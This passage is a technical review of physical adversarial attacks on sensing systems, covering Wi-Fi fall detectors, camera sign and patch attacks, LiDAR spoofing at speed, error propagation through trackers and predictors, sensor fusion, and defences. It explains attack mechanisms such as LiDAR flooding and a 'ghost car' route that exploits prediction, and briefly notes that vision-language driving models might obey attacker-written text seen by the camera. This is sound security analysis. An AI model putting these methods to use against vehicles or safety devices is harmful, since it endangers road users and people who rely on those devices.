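Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested activity recognition only with untargeted attacks and identification only with targeted ones. They conclude that activity recognition is highly susceptible to attack and that identification is inherently resistant. But targeted attacks are usually harder, so the difference could come from the task, the attack's objective or both.

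The choice of targets also makes the low success rate on identification hard to interpret. For each recording, the white-box tests tried up to five wrong identities, starting with those the model rated most plausible, and aggregated the successes. CSI-Bench has only five people, so the tests covered all four wrong identities. The paper doesn't make clear whether reaching any one of them counted as a success or whether the rate was averaged over the targets. If any one counted, the attack was effectively untargeted, and the low success rate suggests that identification on this dataset really is harder to attack. If the rate was averaged, an attack that always reached one wrong person and never the other three would score 25 percent. Running targeted and untargeted attacks on both tasks would show whether identification is harder to attack.

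They also conclude that simple models resist attack better than large ones, mainly because of the MLP. These are the mean success rates by model on NTU-Fi activities, again averaged over constrained and unconstrained attacks:

| Model | White-box | Transfer, as target | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4.2 ± 2.6 | 7.5 ± 9.6 | 34.3 ± 12.6 |
| LeNet | 45.6 ± 38.2 | 8.8 ± 12.0 | 26.6 ± 11.6 |
| BiLSTM | 33.3 ± 36.7 | 3.4 ± 5.0 | 46.8 ± 39.0 |
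| ResNet18 | 57.8 ± 40.9 | 6.1 ± 7.7 | 57.6 ± 27.2 |
| TimeSformer | 60.6 ± 41.1 | 4.8 ± 6.1 | 58.1 ± 36.7 |

The MLP's row looks suspicious. The white-box attack could tailor its perturbation to each recording, and half of its tests used a budget at least as large as the universal attack's. Yet it averaged only 4.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so none of its eight success rates can have been much above 11 percent. The universal attack's fixed perturbation averaged 34.3 percent. Perturbations computed for other models also did better on average than those computed for the MLP itself. The likeliest explanation is that the white-box search got stuck and missed perturbations that would have worked. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes scaled the universal perturbation to the dataset's average signal, which gives it an advantage on weak recordings, but probably not enough to explain an eightfold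 difference. The MLP may therefore be much less robust than it looks. It also has at least as many parameters as any of the other models, 11 to 96 million depending on the dataset.

The identification results contain similar evidence of a weak search. On CSI-Bench the constrained white-box attack succeeded 5.4 percent of the time, against 2.2 percent for the unconstrained one. Every constrained perturbation fits within the unconstrained budget, so the best unconstrained attack can't do worse. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe their digital set-up as a strict upper bound on what an attacker could do. That might be true of the best possible digital attack, but not of the best one a search finds. The constraints also make the search harder, so some of the fall from 75.4 to 19.3 percent may be due to the search missing successful perturbations.

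The universal attack appears in the paper as a black-box attack, but it probably used the target's own gradients, which would make it white-box by most definitions. At −10 dB, its average success rates were 44.7 and 46.4 percent on the two activity datasets, compared with 7.7 and 13.0 percent for the transfer attack. If the universal attack did use the target's gradients, its higher rates do not apply to an attacker who lacks the model, such as the neighbour in the next flat.

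Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that tests using unconstrained digital attacks drastically overestimate the danger over the air, but they transmitted nothing and compared only two kinds of digital attack. Li and colleagues did transmit, and their targeted attack on activity recognition lost only about a tenth of its success, so a large loss is not inevitable. Their attacker controlled the transmitter, however, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker with a separate radio.

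### Cameras, from photographed prints to roof patches

The first experiments to measure the same attack both digitally and physically used cameras. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio gave the attacker full knowledge of an image classifier but did not adapt the images for printing. A large share still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed. They treated this share as a lower bound, since an attacker who accounted for the camera could presumably do better.

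A year later, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* drew nearly the opposite conclusion from stop signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed clean and altered signs on ordinary paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and gave the photographs to an object detector. These are the results for the attack that did best in software:

| Condition | Clean signs detected | Altered signs detected | Relative loss |
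|---|---|---|---|
| In software, cropped | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| Photographed at 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 55% |
| Photographed at 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 4% |

At 1.5 metres the detector missed nearly three quarters of the altered signs, but it missed nearly as many clean ones. Without the clean prints for comparison, the attack would have looked stronger at that distance than at half a metre. In the digital test, tight cropping had removed the background, which the detector evidently relied on, so it found only 11 percent of the clean signs. That left few detections for the attack to suppress.

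Lu and colleagues also tried perturbations computed from a separate sign classifier, and one set worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, the detector found 7 percent of these signs and 30 percent of clean ones; at half a metre, it found 47 percent and 67 percent. They suggest that the coarser patterns remained visible at a distance. This part of the experiment used only 30 signs, so 7 percent means two signs, and the result is weak early evidence that attackers could design for distance.

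The same year, Athalye and colleagues designed their printed turtle for a range of views. In 2018 Eykholt and co-authors attacked road signs. According to Fang and colleagues, the attackers searched for the best area of the sign to alter, optimised the change within it, and put black and white stickers there by hand. The attack worked in varied surroundings, but the stickers were conspicuous. Guesmi and colleagues counted 94 physical attacks on camera systems by 2023 and were still calling for standard benchmarks and evaluation criteria.

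Recent results differ widely. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that patches added in software lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. When printed, the same patches lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital drop. The paper attributes the gap to printing, which changed the colour of 99.34 percent of the pixels, and to noise that altered pixel values from moment to moment even in controlled conditions. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success with printed patches in real scenes.

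Average confidence doesn't show how often a detector misses an object. With a mean of 0.66, the confidence could have fallen to 0.66 in every picture, and a detector that ignores anything below 0.5 would still find every object. It could also have fallen to almost zero in about a third of the pictures and stayed at 0.97 in the rest, and the same detector would miss the objects in that third.

Woo and Lee show how much can depend on the choice of measure. They compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. The digital tests used pictures taken from about 40 metres up. For each patch, they measured how far the detector's "objectness", its confidence that any object was present, fell.

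| Patch | Fall in objectness, in software | Fall in objectness, printed |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 54–73% | 66–80% |
| Around the car | 79–86% | 25–57% |

The strips worked better than the roof patch in software, but the roof patch worked better on the street. Woo and Lee suggest that viewpoint changes and small placement errors disturb the strips' position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. The roof patch seems to have lost no effectiveness when printed, though the comparison is rough. The digital figure averages the drop in confidence for each car, while the physical figure compares average confidence across two sets of video frames. In a car park, seen from a drone at 60 metres, the roof patch reduced confidence by 25 to 79 percent.

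The digital ranking of the patches reverses when they are scored by mean average precision. By that score, the roof patch did more damage than the strips in every matching digital test, which agrees with the street results. The choice of score also affects the paper's finding that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation didn't help the attacker. In all six comparisons, patches designed with simulated weather lowered objectness less, but average precision more, than patches designed without it. Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and co-authors, so those measurements may be some years old. Woo and Lee give no physical result for a random patch.

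### LiDAR at 60 kilometres an hour

Xiao and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether sensor attacks shown in laboratories would be practical elsewhere. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this for LiDAR on a private road (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, NDSS 2025). Earlier physical tests had reached at most 15 metres, against targets moving at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. Sato and colleagues aimed at a human-driven car from up to 110 metres away as it travelled at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

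Their main attack hides objects by flooding the sensor with laser pulses, so that it loses the real echoes. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, ten metres from the attackers' equipment, and the car made four approaches at each speed. The table shows how often the detection software found the pedestrian with and without the attack. Every miss under attack counts as a success for the attacker. One sensor, the Hesai AT128, needed a modified attack because it uses pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether returning pulses are its own.

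| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack at 60 km/h | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 15% | 32% | 73% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 15% | 50% | 28% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 4% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 53% | 13% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 76% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

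The attack worked against the Livox sensor. Sato and colleagues report that it succeeded at least 96 percent of the time down to 20 metres, the braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour, excluding reaction time. At that speed the car covers ten metres in 0.6 seconds, so if the sensor scans ten times a second, a common rate, four approaches give about 24 frames for each ten-metre row of results. A 96 percent success rate would then mean that the software found the pedestrian in only one of those frames.

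In the Hesai results, the attack had a success rate of 50 percent between 20 and 30 metres, but the software missed the pedestrian just as often with no attack, so the loss relative to this baseline was about zero. Below ten metres, the software found the pedestrian more often under attack than without, which suggests that the baseline is noisy. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at close range to their equipment sometimes failing to detect the LiDAR's own light, which the modified attack needs as a cue. Beyond 40 metres at this speed, the attack hid the pedestrian in every frame.

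Removing most of an object's points did not always hide it. Against the Livox sensor at 10 to 20 metres and 60 kilometres an hour, the attack removed 93 percent of the pedestrian's points but hid the pedestrian in only 85 percent of frames. Sato and colleagues estimate that an attacker has to remove at least 95 percent of the points to fool the software completely.

Countermeasures in newer sensors have changed what an attacker must know. Many of these sensors randomize the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that insert a false object by predicting each pulse. Sato and colleagues could therefore demonstrate insertion at speed only on an older sensor with a fixed scanning pattern, where they created more than 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 metres. Random timing doesn't stop the flooding attack, which needs no prediction, but pulse fingerprinting can hinder it. In indoor tests on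 two sensors with fingerprinting, the original flooding attack removed at most about 20 percent of points. A modified version removed 96 percent on one sensor and all of them on the other, but it requires rough knowledge of where the sensor is scanning at each moment, which makes it a gray-box attack rather than a black-box one. A third sensor's fingerprinting was so simple that the original attack got past it.

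All the driving tests took place on a straight, flat road, and the sensor's height was known in advance. The two sensors also used different detection software, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference between them comes from fingerprinting. The journal version, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), also covers detecting such attacks.

### Why no single discount works

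The LiDAR experiments have no digital success rate to discount, because the attack is a flood of light and nobody first computed it as a change to a file. The same goes for Kortz and colleagues' fake movements, 58 percent of which received the intended label at best. Where researchers did measure an attack both ways, the results look like this:

| Attack | Measure | In software | Physically |
|---|---|---|---|
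| Li and colleagues, Wi-Fi activities | Chosen label | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Li and colleagues, Wi-Fi identity | Chosen label | 99% | 84% |
| Man and colleagues, projected road sign | Chosen label | 98% | 41% at 1 m, 10% at 5 m |
| *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, stop signs | Relative loss of detections | 100% | 55% at 0.5 m, 4% at 1.5 m |
| *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, patches | Fall in confidence | 0.31 | 0.07 |
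| Woo and Lee, roof patch | Fall in objectness | 54–73% | 66–80% |

The share of an attack's digital success that survives outside the computer ranges from almost nothing to all of it. Averaging these rows would be meaningless because they measure different things on models of different ages. They also aren't a fair sample of attacks, because researchers rarely print or transmit a perturbation that has already failed in software.

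A discount is also wrong because it applies the loss directly to the success rate. Physical transmission weakens or distorts the perturbation, and the effect on the success rate depends on how close the model was to changing its answer. The activity recogniser, for example, scored a fall one point above a walk. If the channel halves the attacker's change to the "walk" score, an attack that would have added 1.1 points fails, while one that would have added 3 points still succeeds.

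The experiments suggest that an attack designed without regard to the sensor and the distance can lose most of its effect, as the stop signs did at 1.5 metres. An attack designed for those conditions can keep most of its effect, at least within the range its designers planned for. The physical failure of the first kind is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from the second. An attacker may not need a perturbation that works in software at all if the sensor accepts signals from anybody, as LiDAR does.

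Suppose a fall detector misses 60 percent of falls under digital attack. To find the real risk, its manufacturer would have to transmit the perturbations from the next flat at several strengths and count how many falls the detector misses. It would also have to count the misses with random signals of the same power and with no attack. It can't simply multiply the 60 percent by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's ratio for CSI-Bench, about a quarter, and report a real risk of 15 percent.

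## When does a fooled model change what the whole system does?

In a simple fall detector, a fall that the model misses triggers no alarm, because hardly any software runs between the model and the phone call. A car runs much more software after its neural network has picked out the objects in one frame (a single picture or laser scan). A tracker links detections over time, fusion combines them with other sensors' data, and a predictor estimates where each object will go. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns them into steering and braking. Each of these steps can discard the network's error, pass it on or make it worse.

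### Three detections in five frames

Suppose a tracker accepts an object as real once the detector has found it in at least three of five frames. An attacker tries to make the detector report a car that isn't there, and succeeds in each frame with probability p. If the frames are independent, the tracker accepts the false car with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four frames out of five. A per-frame success of 60 percent yields 68 percent, and one of 30 percent yields only 16 percent. The tracker therefore weakens a poor attack and slightly strengthens a good one.

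The attacker's objective matters more over a longer drive. Ten such groups of five frames last about five seconds at ten frames a second. If the tracker keeps any object it has accepted, a false car has to be accepted only once, so even the 30 percent attack succeeds 83 percent of the time. A pedestrian has to stay hidden in all ten groups, which an attack that hides the pedestrian in 60 percent of frames achieves 2 percent of the time.

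Real frames are not independent, because successive ones show nearly the same scene. In an extreme case, an attack might work in every frame on sunny days and in none on dull days, with three days in ten sunny. Its per-frame success rate is still 30 percent, but the tracker accepts the false car on 30 percent of days, rather than the 16 percent expected if frames were independent. A longer drive doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

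### Cars that remember road signs

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested three published attacks, one each by the teams of Eykholt, Zhao and Jia, on four recent car models from leading brands. The researchers borrowed or rented the cars and used printed patches to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They knew nothing about the cars' software and computed each patch on one of two surrogate detectors. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

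Of the four cars, one read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The researchers ran each combination three times. Two worked every time, both against the stop-sign reader of the car that read both signs, and the other 28 never worked. In the original papers, the attacks had transferred between academic models 52 percent of the time on average. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate, 90 percent, and had already fooled a commercial car, but it fooled none of these four.

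Three failures are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. But chance is unlikely to explain 84 failures in 84 attempts. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because none had public code, so errors in the copies may have caused some failures. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

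They then looked for a reason and found that three of the cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its location, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the spot. These three cars still behaved as though the sign were there.

Let q₁, …, qₘ be an attack's chances of success at the m moments when the car could detect and memorise a sign. If the moments are independent,

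chance of hiding a real sign = q₁ × … × qₘ

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qₘ)

If an attack has a 50 percent chance of fooling the model at each of five moments, hiding works 3 percent of the time and planting works 97 percent. The researchers applied this calculation to printed stop-sign attacks they had measured on academic models, with full knowledge of each model. The last column averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of up to a second.

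| Hiding attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and co-authors | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 7% |
| Zhao and co-authors | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 45% |
| Jia and co-authors | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 48% | 5% |

The rows also show how much the frames differ with distance. Putting the average for Jia and co-authors' attack into the three-in-five formula gives 45 percent, but the formula gives almost zero at 15 to 20 metres and 99 percent within 5 metres. Only the range from 20 to 25 metres gives a result close to 45 percent.

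Memory can also change which attack works better. Zhao and co-authors proposed one attack for hiding stop signs and another for planting them. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often in individual frames. Over a whole approach, the calculation gives a success rate of 45 percent for hiding and 88 percent for planting. The researchers tried only hiding attacks on the real cars, so it is still a prediction that planting a false sign is easier. The calculation also treats successive moments as independent, which probably makes hiding look too hard and planting too easy.

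Memory doesn't explain all of the cars' resistance, because the one car without it was never fooled and the only car that was fooled had it. The cars' models may differ from the surrogates in ways that make the patches fail.

The slow test speed may also have helped the cars recognise the signs. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, so covering 50 metres took 22 seconds, compared with under four at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, and an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding it in each second, the sign stays hidden on about 10 percent of the slow approaches and two thirds of the fast ones. Attacks that failed on the car park roof might therefore succeed more often on a road.

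Whether an attacker can make a car act on the wrong sign depends on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at a distance. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work close up.

### A graph of how errors spread

Sign memory is one mechanism in one product, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to describe such mechanisms generally, for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. They examined 121 papers and devised the System Error Propagation Graph, a diagram of how an attack leads to a physical result.

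Its nodes are of three types: attacks (such as false laser returns), errors in parts of the system (such as a false detection) and physical consequences (such as a collision). Arrows join the nodes, and each arrow carries a condition that must hold for the error to pass. One arrow can have several sources, as when a camera error and a LiDAR error must occur together. Each node also has up to six attributes:

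| Attribute | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Whether the error affects one frame, several frames or every frame |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds an ordinary fault |
| Distance | How close to the vehicle the error appears |
| Dynamic target | Whether the victim vehicle is moving |
| Dynamic impact | Whether the error changes over time, as a moving ghost car does |

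Rules determine how an error's attributes change along the route. By default, an error inherits the attributes of the error that caused it. Conditions outside the attacker's control limit precision to "medium", and a per-frame success rate below 90 percent limits continuity to "medium". A tracker can raise continuity from "medium" to "high" by filling in missing frames. An error must change over time to mislead a tracker or a predictor, and it needs medium continuity for a tracker and high continuity for a predictor. When the system combines sensors, an error passes only if it dominates the combined result. An error can cause braking or a collision only if it is close to a moving vehicle.

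### The ghost car

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rules with an attacker who uses false laser returns to make the victim brake for a car that isn't there. The direct way is to make the detector report a car just ahead, which causes the planner to brake. But a real car at that distance would return a dense cloud of points, and attackers have difficulty faking such a cloud closer than five metres against modern sensors and good detectors.

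The longer route starts with a ghost at medium range that appears to move. The false detections come and go, but their medium continuity is enough for the tracker to link them into a steady track. That track has high continuity, which is enough for the predictor. The predictor then extends the ghost's movement into the future and can place it close to the victim.

Suppose the victim travels at 15 metres a second and the ghost, 30 metres ahead, appears to travel at 5. The gap shrinks by 10 metres a second, so the predictor forecasts a collision in three seconds and the planner brakes immediately. The attacker therefore doesn't need to create a ghost at close range.

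This makes the longer route more feasible in theory. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing equipment can produce a sustained, moving ghost, but they did not test the whole route on a vehicle. The route also depends on the system giving the LiDAR more weight than the camera, which sees an empty road. The LiDAR must also not randomise its pulses, because that defeats most attempts to insert objects.

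### Eight findings and three demonstrations

From their graphs, Zhang and colleagues draw eight findings:

- Fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder, but researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that used it.
- Weather, light and limited knowledge of the victim reduce the attacker's control over the error.
- Some attacks work only if the error lasts. In one experiment, sustaining a false prediction for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.
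- Errors close to the vehicle are the likeliest to cause braking or a collision, and often the hardest to produce.
- Researchers often test attacks on simplified systems that lack the safeguards of real driving software.
- Errors that affect planning indirectly, such as a misread sign or a delay, do harm only in particular traffic situations.
- Tracking and prediction can amplify a detection error if it is precise and sustained enough.
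- An error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position spreads widely, because detection, prediction and planning all use that estimate.

Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, shows what a simplified test can miss. Researchers have fooled one type of neural predictor, but Apollo uses that type only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths each object's path and may skip prediction for objects that barely move. One published attack makes a parked car seem about to pull out, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would make no prediction for that car.

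They also demonstrated three new routes on recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset. In the first, they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the predictor to use, so the system made no prediction for the car even though the detector had seen it throughout. In the second, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the combined camera and LiDAR detector missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. In the third, they shifted the system's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the predictor wrongly expected another car to accelerate towards it.

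These demonstrations show that the errors can spread, but not how often they do. Zhang and colleagues made the changes in software and chose illustrative scenes. The recordings also did not change in response to the system's output, so the tests could not show whether a vehicle would have braked or crashed.

Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen other specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53 percent were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The categories are also coarse. Attacks that work in 30 percent and 89 percent of frames can both have medium continuity, yet the three-in-five tracker would accept the weaker attack 16 percent of the time and the stronger one 99 percent of the time. An unbroken route also gives little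 indication of how likely an error is to reach the end. If an error has to pass four arrows and has an 80 percent chance of passing each, it reaches the end 41 percent of the time.

### Does combining sensors protect the system?

Sensor fusion can make one kind of attack harder and another easier, depending on how the vehicle settles disagreements between sensors. Suppose separate attacks on a camera and a LiDAR each work 60 percent of the time, independently, and the attacker tries both. If the vehicle accepts an object that either sensor reports, hiding a pedestrian requires both attacks to succeed, which happens 36 percent of the time. Inventing a pedestrian requires only one to succeed, which happens 84 percent of the time. If the vehicle accepts only objects that both sensors report, hiding a pedestrian works 84 percent of the time and inventing one works 36 percent.

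In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the system compares their results. In early fusion, a single model receives combined data or features from all the sensors and learns how much weight to give each. Its rule for settling disagreements between sensors is implicit in its parameters, and an attacker may find inputs that make it follow one sensor over the others.

In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars' perception, only seven of which concerned sensor fusion. Three of the seven manipulated a single sensor. Cheng and co-authors altered only the camera's input. Hallyburton and co-authors altered only the LiDAR's input, keeping it consistent with the camera's picture, which is a poor guide to distance. Shen and co-authors sent false satellite-positioning signals when the vehicle relied on them more than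 on its other sensors. Fusion makes attacks harder, but these attacks show that a second sensor doesn't guarantee safety even when it works perfectly.

The other four manipulated more than one sensor. Khan and colleagues describe what an attacker would need to make a camera and a LiDAR detect the same false pedestrian using separate signals. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the vehicle, a way to affect each sensor, and a rough idea of how the two are mounted relative to each other, so that both fakes appear in the same place. The fakes must also appear within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. In 50 milliseconds, a car at 60 kilometres an hour moves 83 centimetres, which could leave a visible gap between the two false pedestrians.

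A physical object avoids the timing problem because it is in view of every sensor at once. Cao and co-authors designed objects that a camera and a LiDAR both missed, and Zhu and co-authors extended the idea to radar. The difficulty is then finding one shape and surface that works against all the sensors.

Khan and colleagues also simulated the false pedestrian. They pasted a picture of a real pedestrian into a recorded street scene, added matching LiDAR points, and gave the result to a detector called PointPillars. It detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. They conclude that the attack defeats fusion, but PointPillars in its standard form uses only LiDAR, and they list it among LiDAR detectors elsewhere in the paper. The false LiDAR points alone may have caused the detection. A fairer test would use a detector known to combine camera and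 LiDAR data, and would try the false image and the false points separately as well as together.

Xiao and colleagues similarly find that neither fusion, trained perception models nor closed-loop control can completely defend a system against signals that its sensors were never meant to measure. In closed-loop control, the system keeps correcting itself from new measurements.

### When one model does everything

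The error graph assumes separate modules. Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving actions, and systems built on large general-purpose models, and call both designs unusual. But in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe an industry trend towards these designs and warn that a disturbance in perception can directly alter low-level control in such systems.

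An end-to-end model may have no object list that a tester can check for a missing pedestrian, and no tracker whose rule the tester can look up. The model may still have learned to smooth over a bad frame, but only testing will reveal how many bad frames it tolerates. The attacker aims to shift a number, such as the steering angle. If an attack turned a car one degree off course at 15 metres a second and nothing corrected it, the car would drift half a metre sideways in two seconds. By then its camera would have a new view of the lane, and the model might correct the drift or add to it. A recording can't show which, because its frames don't change with the model's steering, so the model has to be tested while steering a real or simulated vehicle.

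Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite DriveVLM and CarLLaVA, which use vision-language models (models that process pictures and text together) to interpret a scene and help plan the drive. Such a model might describe a scene wrongly and still choose a safe action, or choose a dangerous one after describing the scene correctly, so an attack's success in changing the description is a poor measure of its danger. If a robot takes instructions in words, a tester should also check whether it follows words that an attacker has written where its camera can see them.

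### What to add to a threat model

An objective such as "the detector misses the stop sign" needs a system-level outcome beside it, together with the time for which the error has to last. For the sign readers, the addition might run:

- Outcome: the car passes the stop sign without ever having displayed it.
- Duration: from the moment the car could first read the sign until it passes, no detection lasts long enough for the car to memorise it.

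The ghost car makes the victim brake hard on an empty road, but only if the error lasts until the tracker starts tracking the ghost and the predictor predicts that it will be in the victim's path. The description of an outcome should include the traffic situation, because missing a stop sign at an empty junction may break the law without causing a crash.

The fall detector needs the same two lines. Suppose it examines a new five-second window every second and raises the alarm if any window looks like a fall. A half-second descent lies wholly within four or five windows, and the neighbour has to suppress the alarm in all of them. If the neighbour had an independent 80 percent chance in each window, the attack would succeed 33 to 41 percent of the time. But successive windows share four of their five seconds, so the detector will often miss the fall in several windows together, and the true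 figure may be much higher. A laboratory should therefore count missed alarms per fall rather than per window.

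## Which defences answer which threat model?

Which defence would stop an attack depends mainly on where the attacker enters the sensing chain, because each family of defences acts at one point in that chain and leaves other routes open. Counting missed alarms in a laboratory shows whether an attack works, but not which defence would stop it.

| Defence | Where it acts | What it can stop | What gets past it |
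|---|---|---|---|
| Signing or isolating sensor data | Between the sensor's output and the model | Software that reads, edits or replays measurements | Any false signal that reaches the sensor |
| Filters, shielding and changed sensor design | Inside or around the sensor | Signals the sensor was never meant to measure | Signals of the expected type, such as false laser returns; stickers |
| Plausibility checks and cross-checks | After the measurement | Fakes that break a physical rule or that another sensor contradicts | Fakes that satisfy the check |
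| Adversarial training and randomised smoothing | In the model | Perturbations up to a chosen size | Larger changes; tampering with the model's output |

### Protecting a measurement once it exists

*Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes VERSA, a design for the small, cheap processors in devices such as motion sensors and thermostats. It keeps sensor data secret even if malware controls all the device's software. Separate hardware monitors the processor and blocks access to the sensor by default. To permit a reading, the owner's phone or home gateway sends a token that is valid for one run of one specific program. The program must run from start to finish without interruption, and it erases its traces before it ends. If other software tries to read the sensor or interrupt the program, the hardware resets the device, and the restart routine wipes the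 memory.

VERSA's computer-checked proofs concern secrecy, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave out physical attacks and denial of service. A reset is a safe failure when the danger is a leak, but an attacker who wants to disable a fall detector could use malware to keep triggering resets so that it never raises an alarm.

*SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) protects the integrity of sensor readings as well as their secrecy. Once trusted software has configured the sensor, a switch gives a fixed hardware controller control of the sensor until the next reset. The controller encrypts each reading and attaches a tag, a code that nobody can compute without a secret key held in hardware. Ordinary software carries the encrypted reading and tag through memory, but it can't decrypt the reading or change it without being detected. A new processor instruction releases the reading only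 if the tag is correct and the reading comes later in the sequence than the last one accepted.

In a prototype with an accelerometer, a reading reached the processor in 51.9 microseconds, of which encryption and decryption took 0.3. The system handled 5.3 percent more readings per second than a conventional one, because dedicated hardware also sped up communication with the sensor. The main drawback was power use, which rose from an estimated 118 to 368 milliwatts.

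Noori and Shepherd exclude manipulation of the physical quantity that the sensor measures from their threat model. If an attacker shook the accelerometer with sound, the controller would sign the false reading like any other. They also trust the wiring between sensor and controller, although an attack on fingerprint readers that helped motivate their work manipulated traffic on similar wiring.

### Keeping unwanted signals out

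A filter has to come before the step the attacker exploits. In a microphone, a filter after the amplifier comes too late to stop ultrasonic commands. Xiao and colleagues list remedies that act earlier, such as microphones that respond less to ultrasound and amplifiers with less distortion. Preventing aliasing, in which a fast vibration appears as a slow one, also requires a filter before the sensor samples the signal. Sampling at random moments helps too, because it turns the false slow signal into noise.

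These measures do little when the attacker's signal resembles the intended one. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, tabulate 15 published defences, mostly against attacks on sensors for motion, pressure, magnetism, light and sound. They report that six fail against signals in the sensor's own frequency band, and seven fail once a strong signal has pushed the sensor to its maximum. They also note that a stronger magnetic field can penetrate even a thick shield, so a claim that a shield works needs to state a limit on the attacker's power.

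A shield around the fall detector would block the Wi-Fi signals it needs. Shielding the wall between the flats makes more sense, since it would weaken the neighbour's transmission and leave most of the household's own signals unaffected. The neighbour could still compensate by transmitting at higher power.

Adding identical sensors doesn't help if interference arrives through a power cable they share. Xiao and colleagues describe a cheaper way to detect electromagnetic interference, using a dummy circuit that picks up interference as the real sensor does but can't respond to the quantity being measured. If the dummy registers anything, somebody is probably interfering.

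### Checking whether a measurement makes sense

LiDAR software can delete isolated points, loose clusters and points beyond the sensor's range. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) argues that such filters reduce crude attacks but not attacks in which the false points form the shape of a real object or stay consistent over time.

Filters that look for suspicious points also can't find a real object whose points are missing. *Navigating Threats* describes an attack that removes real points, and existing defences were ineffective against it. The attack's developers proposed looking for its side effects, including false shadows. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty region behind it, so an empty region with nothing in front of it is suspicious.

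*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that the false points from a flooding attack are statistically indistinguishable from real ones if the software has only the list of points. The paper therefore uses the full waveform, the record of returning light from which the sensor calculates its points. According to *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), most commercial sensors don't give their buyers such data, so usually only the LiDAR's manufacturer can use this defence, not the car maker. The same paper notes that most defences against false laser returns protect object detection but not the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

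No check on the measurement alone can catch a fully successful physical deepfake, as Kortz and colleagues define it, because the measurement matches that of a real event. A second sensor can expose a fake that passes every check on the first, depending on how the system settles disagreements between the two.

### Making the model harder to fool

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. With w for the model's parameters, it solves

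choose w to minimise E[max L(x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each training example, adversarial training searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, then adjusts the model's weights w to lower the loss on the perturbed example. The trained model resists the attacks the search found, but it isn't guaranteed to resist others.

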